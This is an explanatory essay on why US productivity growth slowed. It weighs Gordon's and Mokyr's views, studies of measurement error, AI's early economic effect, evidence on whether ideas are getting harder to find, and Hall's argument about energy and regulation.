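The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has not yet published total factor productivity for 2026, but it publishes labour productivity, or output per hour worked, every quarter. According to ITIF (2025), labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that. The quarterly figures for 2026 have varied widely. Quartz (2026) reports an annualised rate of 0.3% for the first quarter, which BLS had first estimated at 0.8%, and Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports 3.6% for the third. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity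 grew by 2.1%, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Gordon predicted in 2017 that labour productivity across the whole economy would grow by 1.2% a year over the next 25 years. The BLS figure for business alone is 2.2% a year for 2019–2025. Productivity usually grows somewhat more slowly in the whole economy than in business, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The forecast runs to 2042, but so far it looks too low.

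### Mokyr's case for optimism

Mokyr, a colleague of Gordon's at Northwestern who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, begins by asking why growth was so slow before the Industrial Revolution. People invented things, but they rarely understood why the inventions worked. Mokyr describes a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". Craftsmen could improve a technique by trial and error only up to a point. Once science began to explain how techniques worked, engineers could take them much further.

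Technology helped science in return, partly by raising new questions. The Wright brothers flew before anyone had a good theory of wings, and their success encouraged physicists to look for one. Fifteen years later Ludwig Prandtl published a way to calculate a wing's lift and drag, which led to better aircraft.

Technology also gave scientists instruments. In an essay for VoxEU, an economics website, Mokyr writes that an improved microscope lens from the 1820s helped lead to the germ theory of disease. X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, was crucial to discovering the structure of DNA forty years later. If better instruments speed up science, Mokyr argues, today's should make it advance faster than ever. Lasers and powerful computers are useful in almost every field, and searchable databases help researchers find and combine results once kept in separate libraries. The cost of sequencing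 a human genome fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $1,250 in 2015, halving roughly every ten months.

Mokyr accepts that inventors picked the lowest fruit first, but replies that science builds "taller and taller ladders". He adds that the demand for new technology never runs out, because inventions create problems that call for more inventions. For example, bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and fertiliser runs off into lakes and feeds harmful algae.

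Earlier predictions that progress would run out also failed. The economist Alvin Hansen warned of "secular stagnation" in 1939, in the middle of what was, by Gordon's own figures, the fastest half-century of productivity growth. Mokyr suggests that an observer in 1775 could have used Gordon's arguments to dismiss British steam power, because it was not new and had so far had little effect.

### Does Mokyr's argument predict fast progress?

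The failed predictions are a reason to distrust confident pessimists, but they do not show how fast technology will improve. Optimists have a poor record too. Stine, for example, forecast near-infinite speeds by 1982, while anyone who predicted in 1960 that airliners would get no faster would have been right.

Better tools are also not enough to produce faster growth. The cost of computation fell about 1,700-fold between 1985 and 1995, yet Gordon's figures show weak productivity growth for most of that decade. Gordon similarly said in the debate that researchers had already had the internet for about twenty years and that many of its benefits had arrived. Whether better tools speed up growth depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make, which is a question about research productivity.

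The argument about new problems gives more reason to expect continued invention than rising measured incomes, because some inventive effort only repairs earlier damage. Mokyr accepts this and gives an example. Suppose a wind farm that produces electricity at 15.5 cents per kilowatt-hour replaces a fossil-fuel plant that produced it at 15 cents. Measured productivity falls by about 3%, even though the switch reduces damage to the climate.

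In his paper, Mokyr finds no technological reason for growth to slow, but says the question of whether the feedback between science and technology will eventually weaken "will probably remain unresolved". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks history proves stagnation, but it gives no rate of growth. In the debate with Gordon, Mokyr went further and said he could not see how modern tools would fail to produce a rapid acceleration. Total factor productivity has not yet accelerated much, though Mokyr also expects major technologies to take decades to have their full effect.

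At least one of the tools has turned out better than Mokyr expected. In 2017 he thought AI might become the world's best research assistant but never its best researcher. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of AI speeding up research: the apparent resolution in 2026 of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids.

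### Is the slowdown a statistical illusion?

Mokyr also doubts the productivity figures. He argues that statisticians designed GDP for an economy of wheat and steel, and that it misses much of the value of free online services, better medical care and greater variety. The average American supermarket stocked about 9,000 products in 1975 and almost 47,000 in 2008.

Few economists deny that official figures miss such benefits. But this can explain a slowdown only if the figures miss more than they used to. Gordon replied in the debate that GDP also left out many of the benefits of earlier inventions, including cleaner streets after cars replaced horses.

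Mokyr's best reason for thinking that the error has grown is that hard-to-measure industries now make up more of the economy. Health care rose from 13.1% of American GDP in 1995 to 17.9% in 2016. But the effect of that shift is fairly small. If statisticians understated the growth of health care by three percentage points a year throughout, its larger share would add

(0.179 − 0.131) × 3 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

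to the yearly error for the whole economy.

Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago reported in 2017 that US labour productivity growth slowed from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015. Over eleven years, that 1.5-point gap adds up to about 17% of output. Syverson calculated that if the slowdown was not real, the official figures for 2015 must have missed at least $3 trillion of output, or more than $9,000 per American.

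Syverson then looked for signs of this missing output. Published estimates of the value that people get from internet services, beyond what they pay for them, fell far short of $3 trillion. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries. If unmeasured digital benefits were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that produced or used more digital technology, but it was not. Finally, errors in measuring the digital industries could explain even a modest part of the gap only if those industries had grown several times as fast as the official figures showed.

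In 2016, David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether errors in official statistics explained the slowdown in labour productivity growth by correcting some of the errors. They found that the statistics understated improvements in computers and communications equipment, and that for some products the understatement had got worse. But the United States was making less of this equipment at home, so the errors had less effect on measured American output than before. Correcting them raised labour productivity growth more in 1995–2004 than afterwards, which made the slowdown larger.

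Byrne and colleagues treated free services such as internet searches separately, because these make people's spare time more enjoyable or useful without making the market economy more productive. They found that even counting these gains would not make up for the slower growth in the market economy. Corrections for globalisation and fracking were also small.

Their work and Syverson's make it very unlikely that measurement errors explain most of the slowdown after 2004. These studies don't settle whether people's lives improved more slowly, because the value of a longer life or a better-informed patient is much harder to estimate than the price of a computer.

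### Why new technology can lower measured productivity at first

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson have proposed a narrower measurement problem, which they call the productivity J-curve. It concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which many industries can use. To benefit from one, a company usually has to retrain its staff and reorganise its work. This takes money and time, but statisticians count little of the result as investment.

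Suppose a company with 100 employees produces 100 units of output, then moves 10 employees to redesigning its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but it isn't counted as output. When it is finished, all 100 employees do ordinary work again, and the new methods raise output to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the earlier figure left out the value of the redesign work.

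Factories adopted electricity slowly for similar reasons. As Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee, manufacturers had arranged their factories around one large engine that drove every machine through belts. They gained the most from electricity only after redesigning the buildings and the work. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first power stations, and about half around 1920. Gordon's figures fit this account, with productivity growing slowly from 1890 to 1920 and rapidly afterwards.

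Computers had a much weaker effect. They were common in offices by the 1980s, but productivity growth did not pick up until about 1995, and the boost lasted roughly a decade. So a long delay does not guarantee a large gain, and we cannot tell from a period of weak productivity growth whether a great technology is on its way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that counting the hidden investments connected with computers and software would make total factor productivity in 2017 15.9% higher than the official figure. That is a large correction to the level of productivity, but if it built up over about forty years, it added less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Only the part that arose after 2004 could help to explain the slowdown that began then.

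### Ageing, smaller families and services

In *Fully Grown* (2020), Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston explains most of the slowdown without assuming that inventors ran out of good ideas. Vollrath finds that growth in GDP per person fell by 1.25 percentage points, from an average of about 2.25% a year between 1950 and 2000 to about 1% between 2000 and 2016.

Vollrath estimates that about 0.8 points of that fall came from slower growth in the amount of work and skill per person. Families had fewer children after the baby boom, so fewer young workers replaced those who retired. Average schooling also rose more slowly than it had while secondary education was spreading. Another 0.2 points came from the shift to services, and most of the rest came from less movement of workers between firms and regions. Vollrath found little role for taxes or regulation.

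The shift to services slows growth even if no industry gets worse at innovating. If productivity rises by 3% a year in goods and 1% in services, and each makes up half of the economy, the average is 2%. If goods become so cheap that people spend only 30% of their money on them, the average falls to 1.6%. Vollrath regards this as a sign of success, since cheap factory goods let people afford more health care and restaurant meals. He also attributes smaller families mainly to higher living standards and women's greater control over their own lives.

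Official figures for recent decades largely support this account. BLS estimates that private business output outside farming grew by 4.0% a year in 1990–2000 and by 2.7% in 2019–2025. Between those periods, growth in labour and capital inputs fell from 3.1% to 1.6%, while total factor productivity growth rose slightly, from 0.9% to 1.0%. Slower growth in inputs accounts for the whole difference. Ageing is only part of the reason, because capital grew more slowly as well as hours worked.

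Vollrath's account explains the slowdown after 1970 less well. Total factor productivity measures output for a given amount of labour and capital, so a shortage of young workers does not directly lower it. Vollrath's first period also combines the fast growth before 1970 with the weak decades after it, which hides much of the fall in productivity growth that Gordon wants to explain. Gordon attributes about half of the slowdown in GDP growth after 2006 to fewer hours of work, partly because baby boomers were retiring, so he and Vollrath disagree less about the recent slowdown than it seems from their books.

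### What AI has added so far

AI has increased American output so far mainly because companies have spent so much on it. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates the gain using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of this went on imports, which do not count towards American GDP, so the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Higher share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brought the total gain to about 0.6%.

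The growth from building data centres reflects extra demand rather than technical progress, and Furman expects most of it to reverse if the building boom ends. A country that builds more data centres produces more, but it also uses more labour and capital. Total factor productivity rises only if businesses then produce more from the same resources. Furman left any such productivity gain out of the calculation and describes the signs of it as "debatable and not large".

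Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board came to a similar conclusion in a study mostly completed in June 2026. They found that AI's effect on national productivity was still small, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI came into wide use. But they think large and lasting gains are likely, because businesses are adopting AI widely, related inventions are following, and the technology keeps improving.

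Some economists think AI has already begun to raise productivity. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, began to see signs of AI in the national figures after statisticians revised them upwards, and changed his assessment in March 2026. Ma (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who inferred that AI had contributed a lot because output in the information and communications industries had risen while employment fell. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers one sector in one quarter, and employment may have fallen partly because some of those companies had hired too many people during the pandemic.

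Surveys help explain why the effect is hard to find. In one survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that typical American companies used AI shallowly, and that the measurable gains were smaller than executives believed.

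The eventual productivity gain from AI depends on how much of the economy's work it affects and how much it reduces the cost of that work. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT multiplied a share of just under 5% by an average cost saving of about 15%, and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7% over ten years. Both numbers came from early studies of much weaker models, and the estimate left out any effect on research. If AI affected 15% of work and saved 30% of its cost, the gain would be 4.5% over ten years, or over 0.4 percentage points a year.

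Even a gain of that size would be hard to see in the national figures for some time. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series from the St. Louis Fed, shows total factor productivity growing by 3.9% in 2021, falling by 1.1% in 2022, and growing by 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Growth slowed in 2025 while spending on AI rose quickly, but one year proves little when the figures vary this much. If yearly growth typically varies by one percentage point for unrelated reasons, a lasting increase of half a point would take about 16 years to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Studies of individual companies and industries should detect AI's effects much sooner.

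## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

To find out how quickly discoveries get harder to make, economists measure research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the research effort behind it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) made the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that research productivity had fallen sharply in almost every field they examined.

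### Eighteen times the researchers for the same rate of progress

Many research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, so Bloom and colleagues convert spending into an "effective" number of researchers. They divide it by the average earnings of college-educated men. If an industry spends $10 billion a year on research and such men earn $100,000, the industry has 100,000 effective researchers. Then

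research productivity = yearly growth rate / effective number of researchers.

If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is a continuous growth rate of 35% a year. Over those 43 years, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its starting level, a yearly decline of

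ln(18) / 43 ≈ 6.7%,

or 6.8% before rounding. At that rate it halves about every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Chip companies also work on things other than transistor density, and estimates range from 8-fold to 26-fold across narrower and broader definitions of relevant research. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall, but that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth, since the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

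The table gives some of the other results from the 2017 working paper. The published article (2020) repeats the 18-fold figure for chips.

| Measure of progress | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 years |
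| Cotton yields (including crop protection research) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | None: rose 1.7-fold | – |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 years |
| Years of life saved from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 years |
| Sales of 469 listed companies | Three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 6 years |
| US total factor productivity | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |

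Bloom and colleagues could not find research spending by disease for heart disease and cancer, so they counted scientific publications. The heart disease figures in the table count only publications about clinical trials and show a 25-fold fall in research productivity. Counting all publications gives a fall of about 5-fold. For cancer as a whole, the fall was 4.8-fold using trials and 1.2-fold using all publications.

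The company data cover more of the economy but are weaker evidence about ideas. Sales can grow because a company enters a new market or buys a rival, and many companies grow fastest when they are young.

### A model in which each advance makes the next one harder

To explain these results, Bloom and colleagues use a model in which technology improves according to

(dA/dt) / A = α × A^(−β) × S.

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and α is a constant. β measures how quickly past advances make further growth harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever, as many earlier growth models assumed.

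If β is positive, the term A^(−β) shrinks as technology improves. It shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, so research effort has to grow at that same rate to keep progress steady. Rearranging gives

growth rate of technology = growth rate of research effort / β.

For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while the number of transistors grew by 35% a year, so β, the ratio of the two rates, is about 0.2. Each doubling therefore took about 15% more research effort than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3.4, so after a doubling of total factor productivity, sustaining the same percentage growth would take about 11 times as much research.

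By this measure, research on chips had the weakest diminishing returns of any case for which Bloom and colleagues estimated a positive β. Productivity still fell quickly because engineers got through more than 21 doublings in 43 years. Demand for better chips was strong enough to pay for the extra researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that β may be large for the speed of aeroplanes. That fits what happened near the speed of sound, where each further gain required much more power and fuel.

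The model also predicts what would happen if research effort stopped growing. If technology is improving at a rate g when that happens, then t years later it will be improving at

g / (1 + β × g × t).

With a β of 3.4 and initial growth of 1.5% a year, the growth rate would halve in about 20 years and fall to a quarter of its original level in about 59 years. Technology would keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

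Research effort has grown much faster than the population, mainly because a rising share of people and money has gone into research, and that share cannot rise forever. If effort eventually grew by only 0.5% a year, in line with a slowly growing population, the model would give long-run growth of about 0.15% a year. AI could change this by adding research effort without adding people.

### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

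In *Must-Read*, a short blog post about an early draft, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) called it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. A doubling today adds far more transistors than a doubling in the 1970s did, so DeLong was not surprised that it takes more people.

Estimates of research productivity depend heavily on the measure of output. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of that period therefore added about 3 million times as many transistors as one at the beginning, but needed only 18 times as many researchers. Measured by transistors added per researcher, research productivity rose about 165,000-fold.

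Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* gives a good reason to expect more from a constant number of effective researchers. If wages double and the effective number of researchers stays the same, real spending on research must have doubled. Those researchers also have better computers and laboratories than their predecessors. In the standard models, the better equipment is enough to keep percentage growth constant, but the data show that in practice it was not.

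DeLong's objection is also much weaker outside computing. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved and new drugs, not in percentages, and still found that research productivity fell. Corn yields less than doubled between 1969 and 2009, so research productivity fell more than 25-fold even if progress is measured in bushels.

Percentages are the right measure for forecasting Moore's law, because the law is a prediction of percentage growth. For that growth to continue, someone will have to pay for the extra researchers. Percentages are misleading, however, as a measure of whether chip engineers have become less capable.

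Another objection is that researchers have changed their goals. Crop scientists also try to make plants resist drought or need less pesticide, and yield growth in an ordinary year does not measure those improvements. Clancy calculates that the share of research aimed at higher yields would need to have fallen by 83–95% to account for the result for corn. Some shift is likely, but one that large is hard to believe. Clancy also cites studies that found falling research productivity among companies in Germany and China, though results for individual Japanese industries were mixed.

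### Can people get better at finding ideas?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, accepts that ideas get harder to find but does not think this alone explains stagnation. People also get better at finding them, because there are more researchers and, as Mokyr also argued, their tools improve. Growth sped up over thousands of years, whereas if growing difficulty were the only factor, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when nobody had yet made the easy inventions. An explanation of the slowdown since about 1970 therefore has to include something that changed around then.

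Bloom and colleagues agree that growth can continue. They attribute steady growth to rising research effort, which makes up for falling research productivity. But their measurements already include the benefit of better tools, because researchers in each period used the tools of their time. In the fields they studied, better tools were not enough to keep growth steady without many more researchers.

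Crawford's argument about timing is harder to answer. American research effort has grown by an average of 4.3% a year since the 1930s. Of the 41-fold fall in research productivity, a factor of 23 comes from that extra effort and less than a factor of 2 from slower growth in total factor productivity. So the model explains why a 23-fold increase in research effort failed to speed up growth. Explaining why growth slowed after 1970 also requires slower growth in research effort or a rise in β. Gordon and Cowen need a similar extra step for the low-hanging fruit argument to account for the date of the slowdown.

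### What 45 years of patents show

Bloom and colleagues measured new ideas indirectly, through economic growth, crop yields and other results. But growth can slow for many reasons, including weak competition or poor use of existing inventions, and their method would count any such slowdown as a fall in research productivity.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to the Census Bureau's records of private companies from 1977 to 2021. They tried to test separately whether research still produced as many patents and whether patents were still associated with growth.

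By the last period in the data, companies obtained about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending as in the late 1970s. Citations from other companies' patents, a rough measure of quality, also rose relative to spending. Among publicly listed companies, patents per dollar fell, as earlier studies had found. But studies of listed companies left out a growing share of American patents. The company data that Bloom and colleagues used have the same limitation.

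Fort and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a company that increased its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.5% more patents. By the mid-2010s, the figure was 4.6%. These are correlations, and in both periods patents grew by a much smaller percentage than spending, but the return on extra spending had not fallen.

The relationship between patents and growth did not weaken either. If a company's stock of patents grew by an extra 10 percentage points over five years, its sales per worker grew by an extra 1.2 points in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points in 2012–2017. Growth that patents could not account for rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's inventions, perhaps because very large companies are better at keeping rivals out, but they did not test that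 explanation directly.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk measured research output by patent applications and found that research workers' productivity rose by about 1% a year. They concluded that the United States was short of research equipment rather than ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, found that the return on research had risen sharply, that the results of research became obsolete faster, and that rivalry between companies had increased. If part of the profit from research comes from making a competitor's product obsolete, a company can therefore earn more from its research while the economy gains less.

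### Do patents measure ideas?

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of invention because companies keep some inventions secret and patents differ greatly in value. A single drug may depend on a handful of patents, while a new phone can involve thousands. In 1982 Congress created a specialist appeals court that strengthened patent holders' rights, and later rulings made software easier to patent. Some of the rise in patents per dollar probably reflects these legal changes rather than more inventions.

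Fort and colleagues address part of this problem by measuring how original each patent was. They compared its text with earlier and later patents, and classed the top 5% as breakthroughs. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply in the 1990s and then fell, but ended the period above their starting level. The relationship between patents and growth also did not weaken, as it should have if companies had been patenting weaker ideas. Even so, companies might not patent the most important ideas.

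Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues largely because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a constant number of researchers obtain 100 patents every year. Those patents add 10% to an existing stock of 1,000, but only 1% to a stock of 10,000. Patents per researcher have not changed, but the stock is growing more slowly, and restoring 10% growth would take ten times as many researchers. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that a rising number of new patents does not guarantee faster growth in the stock.

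Both findings can therefore be true. American companies seem to get at least as many patents for their money as they did in the 1970s, and it still takes more and more research to keep an economy or a chip improving at a constant percentage rate. The patent evidence weakens the conclusion, often drawn from Bloom and colleagues, that the slowdown must have begun in the laboratory. At least part of it may have come later, when companies tried to turn inventions into growth.

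### Are there fewer exceptional researchers per project?

Research productivity would also fall if the average researcher became less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) report in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. If the people with the greatest talent for research were already doing it, expansion would bring in less talented researchers.

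Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from earnings because it can't be observed directly. Researchers who moved to other graduate jobs had earned less before moving than those who stayed. If those who leave are close to the borderline between the two careers, borderline researchers are less able than average ones. Ekerdt and Wu combined this with the growing spread of graduates' earnings and estimated that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Most of the fall came from the expansion of college education.

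A 49% fall in average ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, research productivity in the American economy fell by a factor of eight, or about 5% a year. On these figures, lower average ability explains roughly a quarter of the decline in research productivity.

Bloom and colleagues' method probably misses much of this fall in researchers' ability. They measured research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of graduates, and thought this allowed for differences in talent because less talented researchers earn less and so add less to spending. But if the ability and pay of researchers and other graduates fall together, both spending per researcher and the earnings it is divided by fall, so the method counts a weaker researcher as a full one. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the fall in ability to the expansion of college education,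 which affected both groups.

The average ability of researchers should stop falling when the share of people in research stops rising. If that fall caused part of the past decline in research productivity, that part was temporary, and the permanent obstacle to growth is smaller. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that accounting for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. In one standard model, the adjustment adds 0.5 percentage points a year, which implies an increase from about 0.6% to 1.1%.

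The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that earnings reflect ability, but someone might earn little in research because the job suits them badly or their employer pays poorly. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) offer more direct evidence in an appendix. Scientists and engineers in a group of Americans first surveyed in 1997 scored lower on an aptitude test than those in a group first surveyed in 1979, while other workers showed no such change. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s also received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent.

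Ekerdt and Wu warn that the citation result has other explanations. New inventors may be just as talented but have more to learn before they can contribute. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams, as we would expect if each field had more knowledge to master. The need to learn more would be a lasting obstacle, unlike the fall in average ability.

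### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They concluded that both had become much less disruptive. Their idea was that a disruptive paper makes earlier work less relevant, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on. The score they used is

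disruptiveness = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both it and its sources, and c is the number that cite only its sources. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 50 cite only its sources, the score is (30 − 20) / 100 = 0.1. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

The average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010. The average for patents fell by about 80–90% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, but their share shrank as the total grew rapidly.

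Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that errors in the data had produced the decline. If a database lists no sources for a paper, b and c are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries were more common among older papers, and Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to the shrinking share of these entries over time. When they checked the original documents, they found that most did list sources, which the database had failed to record.

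Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruptiveness still fell by a statistically significant amount when they left such entries out, but a statistically significant fall can be much smaller than 90%. Modern papers also cite more sources, which gives later authors more chances to cite one of those sources and pushes the score towards zero. For patents, Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder pointed out that the study left out citations to patents from before 1976, so patents from around 1980 seemed to have few sources and looked unusually original. Correcting for this removed much of the decline.

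The original figures are therefore probably far too large, though some decline may be real. Even an accurate score would be a poor measure of the pace of technology, because a better battery that builds on known chemistry can be very valuable without making earlier work irrelevant.

### Old fields and new ones

There is good evidence that steady percentage growth within established fields takes more and more research. The pattern appears in chips, several crops and medicine, and changing the definition of research rarely reverses it. It is less certain that this is because the best ideas have run out. Companies may instead have switched to research that protects their market position, and the average ability of researchers may have fallen. In chips, however, engineers can point to specific gains they have already used up, such as lower voltages.

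Research productivity in a field can rise before it falls. In cancer research it rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell steeply. Each publication about a clinical trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 Americans in 1985, but with just over one in 2006. A new field may need time to develop methods and instruments before researchers can make its easiest discoveries.

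New fields could keep overall research productivity constant even if it fell in every existing field. Bloom and colleagues tested this using total factor productivity for the whole American economy, which should reflect any benefit from new fields. Research productivity fell 41-fold after the 1930s, even though semiconductors, jet engines and genetic engineering all arrived in that period. It recovered slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when personal computers and the internet were spreading and breakthrough patents surged, but the recovery did not last.

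Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one gap in this test. Nearly all the extra researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while the number looking for entirely new ones stayed the same. New fields could then be as easy to open as before. They think this split is unlikely, because a growing population should produce more researchers of both kinds, but no one has counted the two groups separately.

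In an established field, forecasters can compare past progress with past research effort and ask whether that effort will keep growing. A field that does not yet exist has no such record, and forecasters cannot use the national average to predict when the next one will open or how fast it will improve.

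## Did regulation, energy and funding slow technology?

Technology can also slow down because people stop pursuing inventions that would have worked. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has long worked on nanotechnology, argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* (self-published, then reissued by Stripe Press in 2021) that Americans could by now have had flying cars and cheap nuclear power if not for regulation, lawsuits and a growing distrust of technology. If he is right, the slowdown resulted largely from choices that people could reverse.

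### Hall's argument

Hall starts from energy, as Crawford explains in The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a review of the book. The argument runs as follows:

1. For about 300 years, the energy available to industrial society grew by about 7% a year. Hall attributes roughly three percentage points of this to population growth, two to better engines and two to greater use per person. He calls the trend the Henry Adams curve, after an American historian who described it over a century ago.
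2. In the 1970s, energy use per American stopped growing.
3. Technologies that needed much more energy then stalled, while computing, which needed little, kept improving. Most technological predictions of the 1950s and 1960s had assumed that energy use would keep rising, according to a passage in Overcoming Bias' *Elois Ate Your Flying Car*.
4. Nuclear power could have kept the curve rising, but regulation made it too expensive. Regulation and lawsuits also crippled the makers of private aircraft.
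5. Governments regulated so heavily because the culture had turned against technology, a change that Hall blames on "green fundamentalism".

Kahn and Wiener's forecasts fit this account, since they did well on computing and badly on almost everything else. But computing was also getting much cheaper, so we cannot tell from their record whether energy or cost explains the difference.

Hall overestimates the damage from lawsuits. He cites a study that put the cost of the American liability system at about 2% of GDP, and concludes that the economy would be twice as large without that cost. Crawford's review includes a correction from the economist Noah Smith, who points out that this confuses saving 2% of output with growing two percentage points faster. The faster growth would double the economy in 35 years, while saving 2% of output every year would make it only about 2% larger, plus any returns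 from investing the savings.

Lawsuits probably hurt the makers of private aircraft. American companies delivered nearly 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. That year Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. Deliveries roughly tripled by 2000 but never came close to the 1978 level, so liability was only part of the reason for the decline.

### Checking the energy curve

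In Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall writes that each American got 2% more energy every year from George Washington's time to Jimmy Carter's. The table compares this claim with figures from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The figures from 1949 onwards come from EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2010* and *Monthly Energy Review December 2018*. Those for earlier years are EIA's estimates of total energy use divided by the population.

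| Year | Energy use per person (million Btu) | Average yearly change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | About 100 | – |
| 1900 | About 125 | +0.4% |
| 1920 | About 200 | +2.4% |
| 1935 | About 160 | −1.5% |
| 1949 | 214 | +2.1% |
| 1960 | 250 | +1.4% |
| 1970 | 331 | +2.8% |
| 1979 | 359 | +0.9% |
| 2000 | 350 | −0.1% |
| 2017 | 301 | −0.9% |

The 1979 peak of 359 million British thermal units (Btu) is equivalent to running 12 kilowatts of equipment all year for every American.

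Hall is right that growth stopped in the 1970s. If energy use per person had kept growing by 2% a year after 1970, it would have reached about 980 million Btu in 2025. EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026) gives a total of 96 quadrillion Btu for that year, or about 280 million per person. (EIA now counts renewable electricity differently, which makes recent totals slightly lower.)

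The steady growth before 1970 is much harder to find. Growth of 2% a year from 1789 to 1977 would have multiplied energy use per person by about 41, but in the official figures it rose only about fourfold. Hall answers that the early totals consist almost entirely of firewood, which kept people warm but powered few machines. That is a good reason to leave wood out, but fossil fuel use didn't grow steadily either. It rose tenfold per person between 1850 and 1900, or nearly 5% a year, then fell by about a fifth between 1920 and 1935.

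The interwar years are also a problem for the idea that progress needs ever more energy. Americans used only slightly more energy per person in 1949 than in 1920. Yet by Gordon's figures, productivity grew fastest in the half-century that includes those years.

### Did scarce energy hold technology back?

Koomey writes in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* that before 1973, energy use and GDP rose together so closely that people spoke of an "ironclad link". After the oil shocks of the 1970s, GDP kept growing while energy use stayed roughly flat.

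One explanation is that Americans began to get more from each unit of energy. According to the EIA, energy use per dollar of inflation-adjusted GDP fell by 0.4% a year from 1949 to 1970 and by 1.9% a year from 1970 to 2010. Better machines account for only part of this, because services grew faster than manufacturing and the country imported more of its goods. But the figures are evidence against Hall's view, as reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, that efficiency kept improving at the old rate while energy use stopped growing.

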